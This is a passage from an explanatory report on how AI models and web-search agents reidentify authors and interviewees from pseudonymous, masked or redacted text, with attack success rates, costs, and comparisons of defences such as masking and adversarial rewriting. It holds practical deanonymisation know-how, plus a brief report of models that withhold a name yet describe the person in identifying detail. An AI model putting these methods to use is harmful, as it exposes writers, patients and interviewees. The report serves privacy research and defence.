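| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

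Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5, but its lead doesn't measure seven weeks of progress because the two are not successive versions of one product. In another of the team's tests, Fable 5.2 cost 3.6 times as much per document as Opus 5.5, partly because it ran at a higher reasoning setting. Two earlier Fable models were already out when Opus 5.5 appeared, but the team didn't ask them to name anyone. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released the day after Fable 5.2, named the writers of 12% of the comments, so a later release doesn't guarantee a higher score.

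DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only open-weight model in the table, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. It scored 5% on the ICML reviews, but this is weak evidence about open-weight models in general because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is among the cheapest models in the study. The team did not test naming people with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that did best at spotting machine-written text.

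Open-weight models were among the best at naming people when they could search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, generated 822 interview transcripts about using AI at work, each based on web pages about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. They then tested how often 15 combinations of model and settings could name the person. The five best named the right person for 47.0 to 48.3% of the transcripts, and two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Attackers can also run such models on their own machines, so no company sees the requests. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) ran models locally for its attribute-inference tests.

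The 48% comes from people, many of them journalists and filmmakers, who have plenty of findable pages about them. Wen and Li also searched, mostly with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published. They kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 matches, or 3.4%, and nobody has confirmed them.

### Why some models do better

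Training exposure probably explains much of the authorship table. Opus 5.5, Argon and Sol all scored 93% at recognising machine-written prose at a medium reasoning setting, so they seem to be about equally good readers. Yet Sol named the writers of 9% of the private reviews, while the other two named about 41%. On stories, Sol did slightly better than both. If Sol were worse at the task in general, it would trail on stories too, but training on less writing by researchers could produce this pattern. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check this.

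Reasoning helps most when the writer is only faintly familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. They grouped the comments by how familiar each model rated the account, based on its user name.

| Model's familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, lowest effort | Fable 5.2, highest effort | Opus 5.5, lowest effort | Opus 5.5, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
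| Unfamiliar | 0% | 7.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 76.0% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 87.8% |

Fable 5.2's jump from 8% to 38% is the most striking result, but it is based on about 19 accounts, and most of the gain came at the highest reasoning setting. Extra reasoning did not improve results on the accounts most familiar to Fable 5.2, perhaps because it could identify them immediately, but Opus 5.5 gained 12 points on its most familiar accounts. The main tests ran Fable 5.2 one step below its highest setting and Opus 5.5 lower still, so an attacker willing to pay more could exceed the 31% and 17% measured on Reddit comments.

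Lermen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they matched accounts by film discussions, which provide little evidence. High reasoning effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99% precision. In their LinkedIn test, which had richer evidence, extra effort helped only at the stricter precision thresholds.

An agent that can search also uses extra reasoning to search more thoroughly. In Wen and Li's test, raising the effort setting increased GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 24.8% to 38.7% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 38.9% to 48.1%. The share of transcripts for which the right name appeared in the search results also rose, from 27% to 43% with GPT-5 Mini and from 42% to 53% with Terra. Across all the models, when the name appeared, the model chose it 91% of the time.

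Finding the right page is therefore the hard part, which may be why the five best combinations scored nearly the same. They all used the same search service and were limited to ten searches per transcript. A better search tool might help an attacker more than a better model would. Using several models might too, since at least one combination succeeded on 506 of the 822 transcripts (62%).

Without search, three open-weight models named 15 to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Even with search available, Kimi K3 often used it only to confirm a guess. For 22% of the transcripts, the model typed the right name into a query before any search result had shown it. When Wen and Li reran those transcripts without search, the model still got 81% of them right. For another 19% of transcripts, it first found the name in the search results, and it got only a quarter of those right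 without search.

Of two equally knowledgeable models, the better calibrated one, whose confidence more closely matches its accuracy, can be far more useful to an attacker. If an attacker gave 1,000 of Desai and colleagues' public texts to Opus 5.5 and Argon and kept only answers with a stated confidence of at least 25%, Opus 5.5 would give about 138 correct names and 43 wrong ones, while Argon would give about 140 correct names and 127 wrong ones.

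More reasoning can also make a model's confidence ratings more reliable. Among the names that GPT-5 Mini marked as high or very high confidence, 44% were right at low reasoning effort and 69% at high effort. An attacker also has to learn how accurate each model's ratings are, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high" and only 44% of the time when it rated it "high".

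### What an attempt costs

Lermen and colleagues reported in February 2026 that investigating each profile with a web-search agent cost them $1 to $4. At that price, investigating 10,000 profiles would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

The cost of each correct name depends on how many attempts succeed. The agent named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On the careers forum it named 9 of 36 people, at $4 to $16 each. If only one account in 100 were identifiable, 10,000 attempts would yield 100 names at $100 to $400 each. An advertiser might not pay that much, but someone who wants to identify one particular account pays for only one attempt.

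Prices have fallen quickly since then. Desai and colleagues recorded what it cost to have 72 models judge whether a person or a machine wrote a document, and whether a person or a machine came up with its ideas. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got both judgements right 59% of the time and cost $18.12 per 1,000 documents. GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, got both right 60% of the time and cost $0.75, about 1/24 as much. If the cost of the agent fell by the same factor, 10,000 attempts would cost about $420 to $1,700.

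That is probably too optimistic for the attacker. An investigation takes many requests, compared with one to judge a document, and web searches have their own fees. The cost of judging 1,000 documents with OpenAI's Sol models fell less, though in under three months, from $38.25 for the version released in July 2026 to $12.52 for the one released in late September. If the agent's cost had fallen only by a factor of three, the 10,000 attempts would cost about $3,300 to $13,000.

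Newer models can also reach the same result in less time and with fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, needed its high effort setting to name 39% of Wen and Li's interviewees. It took 127 seconds per transcript and read about 147,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, did equally well with its reasoning switched off, in 13 seconds and with about 16,000 tokens.

Naming the author of a single text is cheaper still, because it requires no search. With a very similar prompt, judging whether a document was machine-written cost about 20 cents with Fable 5.2. If naming a writer costs the same, processing 10,000 Reddit comments like those in the test would cost about $2,000 and yield about 3,100 correct names, or 63 cents each.

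By the same calculation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost about 4 cents per correct name. But roughly 95% of its names would be wrong, and its stated confidence would hardly help identify the correct ones, so the list would be of little use to anyone who cares whether the names are right.

### Cheaper investigators or better ones

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models threaten pseudonymity mainly by making reidentification cheaper for attackers. They say a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but few targets were worth the hours it took. Results on inferring personal facts from text fit this argument well, since GPT-4 roughly matched careful human readers at about a hundredth of the cost. Staab and colleagues did find cases where human readers needed outside information and the models needed only the text, but a web search often closed that gap.

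The authorship results probably exceed what a human investigator could do. Working from one unsigned conference review at a time, with no list of names and no internet connection, Fable 5.2 named the writers of more than half of the reviews. Under those conditions, a person would have almost no evidence to work from. A close colleague might recognise the reviewer's habits, but nobody has read thousands of researchers closely enough to recognise any of them. People have not been tested on the same task, so this comparison is a judgement, though it is hard to imagine anyone coming close.

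No attacker could have gathered all the reviewers' colleagues, at any price, and asked them about each review. The model therefore gives attackers a new ability, even if colleagues could have made each identification separately, as a defender of the cost argument could reply.

If language models only make reidentification cheaper, a disclosure scenario that already assumes a patient, skilled intruder still describes what could happen to any one person, but the agency must now expect it to happen to everyone. If models also recognise people whom no investigator could, the agency must also correct the scenario's assumptions about what the intruder knows. The evidence supports lower cost alone for web-search agents, and both lower cost and better recognition for identifying authors from their writing.

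### Released text and later attackers

Disclosure control judges a release against the kind of intruder the agency can describe when it releases the data. Wen and Li cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argued in 2009 that data which seem anonymous when released can become identifiable as outside information accumulates. With text, attackers also get better at reading the release itself. On 143 transcripts that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Wen and Li call this a qualitative shift in little more than a year, though the comparison exaggerates the change because the older model is a budget version.

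If a forum had used Opus 5.5 in late September 2026 to test whether the Reddit comments were safe to publish, it would have found 17% of them at risk. By 9 November, anyone could have identified the writers of 31%. Testing with several of the strongest models at their highest settings would have narrowed the gap, but it couldn't have covered models that did not yet exist. Wen and Li want AI developers to test new models for reidentification before releasing them, and designed their transcripts so that researchers can repeat the same test on each new model. Such tests warn people about text that is already public but don't make it any safer.

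Differential privacy's guarantee holds no matter what the attacker knows or how well the attacker reasons, so a stronger model cannot break it. Removing names and applying k-anonymity both depend on a guess about what an attacker can look up or infer, and that guess can go out of date.

Some texts will remain unidentifiable. Someone who has never published anything under a name or a stable pseudonym has left nothing for a model to recognise. Even at its highest setting, Fable 5.2 named only 8% of the commenters it rated as unfamiliar. More reasoning cannot supply details that the writer left out. The people most exposed to future models have already written a lot in public, and their text contains clues that today's tools narrowly miss.

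How much this should worry a publisher depends on how long identification could harm the person identified. A reviewer identified six years after writing a review probably has less to fear from a rejected author than one identified the same week. A post about an abortion, an asylum claim or a violent partner may stay dangerous to its writer for decades, so the writer needs protection from every model released in that time.

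## Redacting identifiers and what remains

Hospitals, courts and research projects mask identifying words before they release documents about people, because they can control what a text contains but cannot know which models people will use on it in ten years. If quasi-identifiers work in prose as they do in tables, masking should prevent direct lookup by name but give much less protection against a reader who combines the remaining details.

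### How software finds the words to mask

Most masking starts with named-entity recognition, in which software marks mentions of people, places, organisations and dates. The program then deletes those words or replaces them with a label such as "[NAME]". Older programs look words up in lists of names and search for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number. Later ones learn from documents marked by hand. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, a 2026 paper on hospital notes, describes the newest approach, in which developers use language models as detectors or to train smaller ones.

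People are an imperfect standard for finding identifiers. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes an experiment in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifiers. The least thorough clinician found 63% of the identifiers and the most thorough found 94%. Software can do better or much worse, depending on the text. One detector trained on a standard collection of hospital notes found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools that used dictionaries found 97%.

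Whether to redact a word can also depend on context. Staff who anonymise rulings at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court must remove "Zurich" when it is part of an insurance company's name and keep it when it means the city, according to *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (2023). Masking too much also does damage. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification with language models, warns that mistakes can change the medical facts. For example, a program that misclassified "Parkinson" as a surname would delete a diagnosis.

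Better software can fix all these errors, but it cannot fix the weakness that quasi-identifiers predict.

### The Safe Harbor list

US health-privacy law lets hospitals share records much more freely once they have de-identified them. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to de-identify records. A hospital can have a qualified expert judge that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 listed items under the Safe Harbor method.

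Fifteen of the items are direct identifiers, including names, email addresses, Social Security numbers, licence plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Two are quasi-identifiers. Under these, hospitals must shorten dates and ZIP codes, as they would now have to do in the governor's record. They must also remove other places smaller than a state and put everyone aged 90 or over in one group. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

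In the example of the invented vet on the gardening forum, Safe Harbor would remove her town, which made her unique, but leave the other five details, which together fit about twenty people. If she had mentioned playing the bagpipes, which no list of fields covers, instead of her town, that might have singled her out just as well.

The rule's second condition partly deals with this: a hospital must not have "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. HHS gives the examples of a note describing a patient as a former president of the state university and a note about a woman who gave birth to so many babies at once that the news reported it. The condition applies to free text as well as tables, and HHS acknowledges that a doctor's account of a patient's life may make identification easy.

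HHS states that knowing about published reidentification methods does not, by itself, count as "actual knowledge" under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule. Hospital staff could therefore know about the experiments on language models and still release notes that satisfy the rule. HHS wanted to keep the method simple, and it concedes that the remaining risk is very small but not zero. That was a reasonable judgement in 2012, when a person had to spend time combining the details in a patient's story.

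### What masked hospital notes still reveal

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Philter, a widely used masking tool, on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. After masking the notes, they trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or visit: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and whether the insurance was public or private.

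The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. The team scored its predictions of the patient's borough on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 82.8 with the full notes, 78.4 with the masked notes and 58.6 with only the diagnosis, so masking lowered the score by only 4.4 points. A diagnosis helps because illnesses cluster by neighbourhood. The rest of the note helps much more, and the team suggests how with an invented patient who loves dressage and so probably lives in a wealthy area.

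The small gap is weaker evidence against masking than it seems, because the full notes probably contained little for masking to remove. If most of them had included the patient's address, the model should have scored close to 100 on them. Safe Harbor also permits hospitals to disclose some of what the model inferred. A hospital may publish a patient's sex, the year of a visit and, usually, the first three digits of a ZIP code, which in New York City mostly identify the borough.

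Jiang and colleagues then searched a database of all the hospital's patients for those who fitted each set of predictions, and picked one at random. At its best setting, the attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% when guessing the most common value of every attribute. The masked notes therefore made identification 37 times more likely, but it remained rare.

The team projects that the same rate would expose more than 800,000 people in US cities. Such rates normally fall as the pool grows, so the projection would hold only if attackers already knew which hospital each patient had used. A stronger attack would probably exceed 0.34%, though. The model was a small one from 2018 that matched patients on only six broad categories, and it could not search the web or use a rare detail such as the dressage.

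### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published 1,250 interviews that its model Claude had conducted about how people use AI at work. Anthropic had recruited the participants through crowdwork websites, and they included 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. All the participants had agreed to public release, and Anthropic had redacted some identifying details.

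The scientists' interviews opened with a request to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. If the project has been published, the answer is close to a summary of a paper that names the scientist. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who discussed published work, and an agent with web search to look for the publications. The agent gave seven matches its highest confidence rating. Li checked each one by hand against the transcript, comparing methods, results, dates and team make-up, and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

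Only some of the six matches named the interviewee. Some were doctoral theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. The agent also found the team behind the seventh project, which had probably not been published yet. Once the paper comes out, the interviewee will be easier to identify, even if the transcript and the model stay the same.

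Two later attacks used the same transcripts. Lermen and colleagues gave their web-search agent the transcripts of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers accepted nine of the 11 names and found contradictions between the transcript and the named person in the other two cases. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews.

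| Attack | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | All participants | 43 | 3.4% of 1,250 participants |

None of these counts has a firm answer to check against, because Anthropic has not published who the participants were. When Li sent the company some examples to verify, its replies dealt with consent. The researchers therefore had to judge each match by how well it fitted, and a colleague in the same narrow field might fit almost as well. Lermen and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either their attack or Li's.

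Wen and Li used repetition to check their matches. Their first search produced a confident answer for 124 transcripts, of which 60 pointed to the published dataset, three to a business and 61 to named people. Repeating the search and rechecking the 60 dataset answers left 43 matches. Repetition removes random guesses, but not a lookalike whom the agent picks every time. In Desai and colleagues' repeated runs, about 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

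The missing answers also make the failures hard to interpret. The 22 scientists whom the agent didn't name may be hard to identify, or the model may have refused to try. The counts therefore show that some participants were exposed, but they don't measure the attacks' precision or recall.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", which is a fair description of partial redaction. But Li points out that in the general workforce interviews, the AI interviewer assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. People also have to recognise identifying details to avoid sharing them, and participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment noticed fewer than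 half of the facts that short texts revealed.

The transcripts could embarrass people, because some scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised collaborators, or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might forbid. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had not withdrawn the dataset by 8 January 2026. For interviews from 23 March 2026 onwards, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses in line with the choices participants make during the session.

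### Interviews with known answers

To measure an attack or a protection properly, researchers need transcripts whose subjects they can name. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a collection of 822 synthetic interviews, for this purpose. One language model listed facts about each real person from the web pages that the person had linked to on Reddit. A second model then used those facts to write an interview with eight questions modelled on the real Anthropic interviews.

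The second model had instructions to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. Two other models then flagged transcripts that still gave too much away or contradicted the facts, and people reviewed everything flagged. They removed all personal names, but judged other names by the speaker's relationship to them, which a standard masking program doesn't do. For instance, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there.

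Thirty people then tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones. They were right in 49.3% of 300 judgements, about the rate expected from guessing. They judged synthetic interviews to be real 105 times out of 150, and real interviews to be real 103 times out of 150.

Like the similar test of SynthPAI, this shows that the interviews sound real, but not that they reveal the same amount as real ones. They probably reveal more, because the model that wrote them was told to include as many facts as it naturally could, and about half of the listed facts appear in some form. AgentDoxx is therefore useful for comparing attacks and protections, but a poor guide to how many interviewees in general are at risk.

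People in some occupations were much easier to identify than others. If only confident answers count, the 15 attackers identified professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. Universities and journals list what each professor works on, whereas an actor shares credits with the rest of the cast.

The strongest models can also recognise people from knowledge learned in training, so a publisher can't prevent reidentification just by checking what is on the web. Wen and Li estimate that a defence aimed only at searchable evidence would not prevent about half of the successful identifications by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, the two best open-weight attackers. Both Gemini models, and GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort, depended more on search. They found the right name in search results before using it three to five times as often as they searched for a name they had already guessed.

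### What each protection achieved

Wen and Li compared protections on 143 of the transcripts, using 12 attackers, each a model with particular settings. The table's last column gives the score of the attacker that did best against each protection.

| Protection | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
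| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase revealing passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Delete revealing passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | – | 21.6% | 58.0% |

In the masking test, Presidio, a standard tool from Microsoft, changed about one character in 240 because the transcripts contained few names. The identifying clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and the number of years it had taken. The "none" row therefore describes text from which people had already removed the direct identifiers. Masking would achieve far more on raw text that still contained the speaker's name.

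At least one of the 12 attackers still named the right person for 85.3% of the masked transcripts. Kimi K3 alone had the same score, so either the other 11 attackers identified nobody it had missed, or the true combined figure is higher. With false details planted in the transcripts, at least one attacker succeeded on 99 of 143 (69%), while the best single attacker succeeded on only 57%. The combined figure is the one that matters to the person in the transcript, because someone determined to identify them can try several models.

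The 85% comes from a sample drawn only from transcripts whose speakers at least one attacker had already identified, so it does not apply to all 822 interviews. The sample also leaned towards easy transcripts. Kimi K3 named 97% of the people in it but no more than 48% of the people in the whole collection. Masking probably protects a larger share of the people who are harder to identify.

The two protections that cut accuracy by about half both targeted the revealing passages. To find these passages, Wen and Li gave a language model the facts about each person and a record of the attackers' searches, and asked which words had revealed the person's identity. They used its answers to train a small open-weight model to mark such passages in new transcripts. Deleting the marked passages removed six times as much text as masking did, so part of the gain may come from the extra deletion. The small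 model was also trained on other AgentDoxx interviews and the same attackers, so it might do worse on other kinds of text.

Planting false details resembles the swapping and noise that statistical agencies use, except that agencies try to keep their totals accurate. An edited interview may give its subject the wrong city or employer, which could mislead anyone studying the data. Several reasoning models used as attackers also were not fooled. When most of the details pointed to one person and one contradicted them, these models treated the contradiction as a transcription error. A false detail that does fool an attacker could lead it to a stranger who fits that detail.

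Telling the model to protect privacy lowered mean accuracy the most, but it doesn't change the text, and an attacker who runs the model would leave the instruction out. It could help when a company controls the model, for example by stopping an agent from identifying people during an ordinary analysis. The effect also varied widely between models. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, whereas Llama 4 Maverick was right slightly more often than without it (47.6% against 42.7%).

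A model may have found a person's name even when it leaves it out of its answer. In 37% of the 989 attempts where the model named nobody, the person's name had appeared in its search results. In 58% of them, the model still described the person in detail, in one case listing a research fellow's field, two institutions and an unusual type of post. Anyone could type that description into a search engine. Anyone who can read the model's search log, such as the user or the search company, may also learn the omitted name.

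### Anonymised court rulings

The best evidence that redaction can work comes from Swiss court rulings. Specialists at the Federal Supreme Court remove identifying details from its rulings with the help of software suggestions. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) asked several language models to name the people involved in 7,673 rulings from 2019. Only the court knew the answers, and it checked the plausible guesses for the study. The models identified one person. Most of their guesses were words copied from the ruling or not names at all.

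The models did much better at identifying famous people, who appear often in training text. The team paraphrased Wikipedia biographies and masked the subjects' names. With five guesses per biography, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of them. This scoring is generous, since "Max Orwell" would count as a match for George Orwell, but the result is far above the one for the rulings.

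The researchers tested whether the rulings could be identified by linking seven of them to newspaper reports by hand, using clues such as the case number or the length of the sentence. They collected about 100 articles for each case because no single article contained enough information. Without the articles, the models identified none of the seven people. When given relevant passages that software had picked from about 1,700 articles, GPT-3.5 identified four people and GPT-4 five, though each gave a full name only once. Neither model solved the two cases that the researchers had found easiest.

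Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of reidentification was minimal for the vast majority of rulings. That was a fair conclusion about the models of 2023, but their results are weaker evidence about current models, because most of the models they tested were small and none could search the web. They tried GPT-4 on only 50 of the rulings, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text, which may have been a refusal. The seven linked cases suggest that the models lacked the newspaper coverage they needed, which a web-search agent can now look for by itself.

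The Swiss result and the AgentDoxx result are compatible if exposure depends mainly on what other information about a person is public. Linkable cases are rare, and the researchers found only seven after a laborious search. If a case never reached the press, the masked ruling may have nothing to link to, however good the model is. Careful masking protects people much less in the few cases that made the news. Over a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after someone had identified them as convicts, which the researchers attributed to careless media coverage.

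Withholding the text also has drawbacks. German courts had published barely 1% of their rulings as of 2021, and Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect this is partly because courts fear poor anonymisation. They would rather courts published more, and regularly used language models to try to reidentify people in their rulings before releasing them. Such a test would find a defendant whose case is already in the newspapers, but not one whose case is reported only later.

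## Rewriting text: how much privacy for how much meaning

Rewriting is a middle option between masking an interview, which keeps most of its wording, and withholding it. A language model rewords the revealing passages. The more it changes, the less an attacker can learn and the less of the original remains.

The disclosure-control paper *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) plots each way of protecting a file by its disclosure risk, R, and its usefulness, U. Strengthening a protection, for instance by adding more noise, moves its point along a curve. An agency can rule out any point that another beats on both measures, then choose the most useful remaining point whose risk it can tolerate.

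Suppose a file holds one number for each of 200 people, with a variance of 1, and an agency adds noise with variance λ² to every number. Duncan and colleagues measure usefulness by how precisely a user can estimate the average, which gives 200 ÷ (1 + λ²). They measure risk by how precisely an attacker can estimate one person's number. If the attacker knows which row is the target's, the risk is 1 ÷ λ². To keep that risk to 5, the agency needs a λ² of 0.2, which lowers usefulness from 200 to 167. If the attacker doesn't know the row, the risk is about 1 even without noise, so the file needs none.

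The trade-off between privacy and usefulness can be much less favourable on real data. In a test on 64,998 US housing records, researchers added noise and then tried to find 771 households with unusual characteristics. Raising the noise parameter λ² from 0.23 to 9 cut the data's usefulness from 81% to 10% of its original value, but only slightly reduced the share of those households they could find.

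Disclosure-control research predicts that no rewriting of a text can keep all its usefulness and remove all the risk of reidentification, because the details that distinguish people are often the ones readers want. Experiments are needed to measure how much usefulness a text loses for a given reduction in risk.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Some of the researchers who first measured how well GPT-4 infers personal facts also used it as a defence. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial anonymisation, which runs two models in a loop.

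1. An inference model reads the text, guesses the attributes the writer wants to hide, and gives its reasons.
2. An anonymising model reads those guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them, deleting details or making them vaguer.
3. The inference model reads the new version, without seeing the old one. The loop stops when it can no longer guess anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

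Here is how the loop might treat an invented post. GCSEs are exams that most English pupils take at 16, and the Angel of the North is a sculpture in Gateshead.

| Version | Text | What the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Thirty years of marking GCSE essays and I still can't spell "rhythm". My wife wants me to retire to the allotment. At least I'd have the Angel of the North watching me dig. | A teacher, over 50, married, probably male, living near Gateshead |
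| After one round | Decades of marking essays and I still can't spell "rhythm". My other half wants me to retire to the allotment. At least I'd have a famous statue watching me dig. | A teacher, probably over 50, with a partner, in Britain |
| After two rounds | After all these years I still can't spell "rhythm". My family want me to work less and garden more. At least the view would be good. | Probably middle-aged or older |

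The last version reveals very little, but it has lost the joke, which depended on the writer being a teacher.

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 short profiles from PersonalReddit, their collection of real Reddit comments. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original text and 66.3% after a commercial masking tool from Microsoft Azure had processed it. The figure fell to 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. The rewriting worked much better when GPT-4 could see the guesses. Without them, it did worse after five rounds of anonymising the text than the loop did after two. Dipper, a model that only paraphrases, gave almost no protection.

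To measure the cost, the team asked 50 people to rate 200 rewritten synthetic texts. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Meaning kept | Readability | Would use it in an online conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure masking | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Loop, one round | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Loop, two rounds | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Loop, three rounds | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Each extra round of rewriting lowered the meaning score by about six points, though even three rounds preserved more meaning than Azure's masking. A round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

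The 41.6% that remains is less alarming than it looks, partly because most of the location guesses that were still correct were about countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 got 46.1% of country labels right but only 1.3% of city labels, compared with 24.6% of city labels after Azure's masking. Some of the correct guesses also relied on stereotypes. After the team removed every mention of the writer's sex from a post about lipstick, for example, the model still guessed it correctly from the topic. However, GPT-4 was both the guesser inside the loop and the attacker in the main test, so a stronger model might notice clues that GPT-4 missed both times.

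### Keeping one fact, or planting a false one

The loop does not account for the text's intended use. RUPTA, the system presented in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), adds a second evaluator that scores how well the text still supports a chosen use, such as inferring the writer's occupation. While the secret is among the privacy evaluator's top guesses, the system edits only to hide it. Once the secret drops off that list, the system edits to restore usefulness while keeping it off.

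Yang and colleagues tested RUPTA on celebrity biographies and on PersonalReddit. They measured the usefulness of the rewritten text by how often a separate program could identify a person's occupation from it. All the rewriting methods in the table ran on GPT-4.

| Method | Biographies: attack succeeds | Biographies: occupation correct | Reddit: attack succeeds | Reddit: occupation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
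| Original text | 100% | 99.6% | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Azure masking | 78.2% | 92.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 52.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% | 37.6% | 13.5% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

RUPTA kept more of the occupations than adversarial anonymisation did, at almost the same risk. The biographies were an easy case because a celebrity's profession comes up throughout the text. On Reddit, where occupation shows only in scattered hints, RUPTA lowered the attacker's success by 14 points but also lowered the occupation score by 23.

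RUPTA also had the advantage of receiving the correct secret and occupation while rewriting. A forum user knows both, but a publisher with thousands of interviews may know neither, nor what future readers will look for.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) misleads the attacker instead of removing clues. The user picks a false value for a personal attribute, or the program chooses one at random, and a model rewrites the text until the inference model no longer predicts the true value. In the spelling joke, it might change essays to invoices and the Angel of the North to the Severn Bridge. A reader would then infer that the writer is a bookkeeper near Bristol, and most of the joke would survive.

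IncogniText cut the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2% on 525 synthetic conversations and from 73% to 12.8% on 196 real posts. Adversarial anonymisation cut it to 43.2% and 40.8%. A language model scored the rewritten texts out of 100 for meaning, readability and invented content. IncogniText scored 92.2 on the synthetic texts and 87.5 on the real ones, while adversarial anonymisation scored 98.8 and 98.0. Frikha and colleagues attribute the gap to the planted clues, which the scoring model counted as errors, and argue that the writer wants them there.

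Replacing personal details with false ones is reasonable for someone posting on a forum, but it would be a serious problem in research data, where a false job or city could mislead researchers.

The very low accuracy figures are also misleading. If a tool always steers readers to a false value, anyone who knows that the writer used it can reverse the guess. For an attribute with two possible values, an attacker who is wrong 93% of the time can be right 93% of the time by choosing the other value. The tool should pick the target value at random and sometimes pick the true one, for the same reason that randomised response sometimes lets people answer truthfully.

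### A whole account at once

These methods treat each text separately, but an attacker can collect everything an account has posted. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured the effect of combining posts for 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship and 250 bloggers. They split each person's posts into two bundles and used a program that recognises writing style to match one bundle to the other. With eight original Reddit posts in each bundle, the program's top eight matches always included the right account, compared with 3.2% of the time for eight accounts picked at random.

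Their own system, AAST, generates several rewrites of each post, then chooses the combination that makes a person's two bundles least like each other and most like other people's. With one Reddit post per bundle, the right account was in the top eight 2.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. With 16 blog posts per bundle, it was in the top eight 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two earlier methods that rewrite each post separately. RUPTA's rewrites also became much easier to link as the bundles grew.

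A writer who tests one rewritten post and finds it safe has learned little about whether the whole account is safe. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that AAST, by making someone's posts resemble a neighbour's, raises the chance that an attacker will name the neighbour.

### Interviews against agents that search the web

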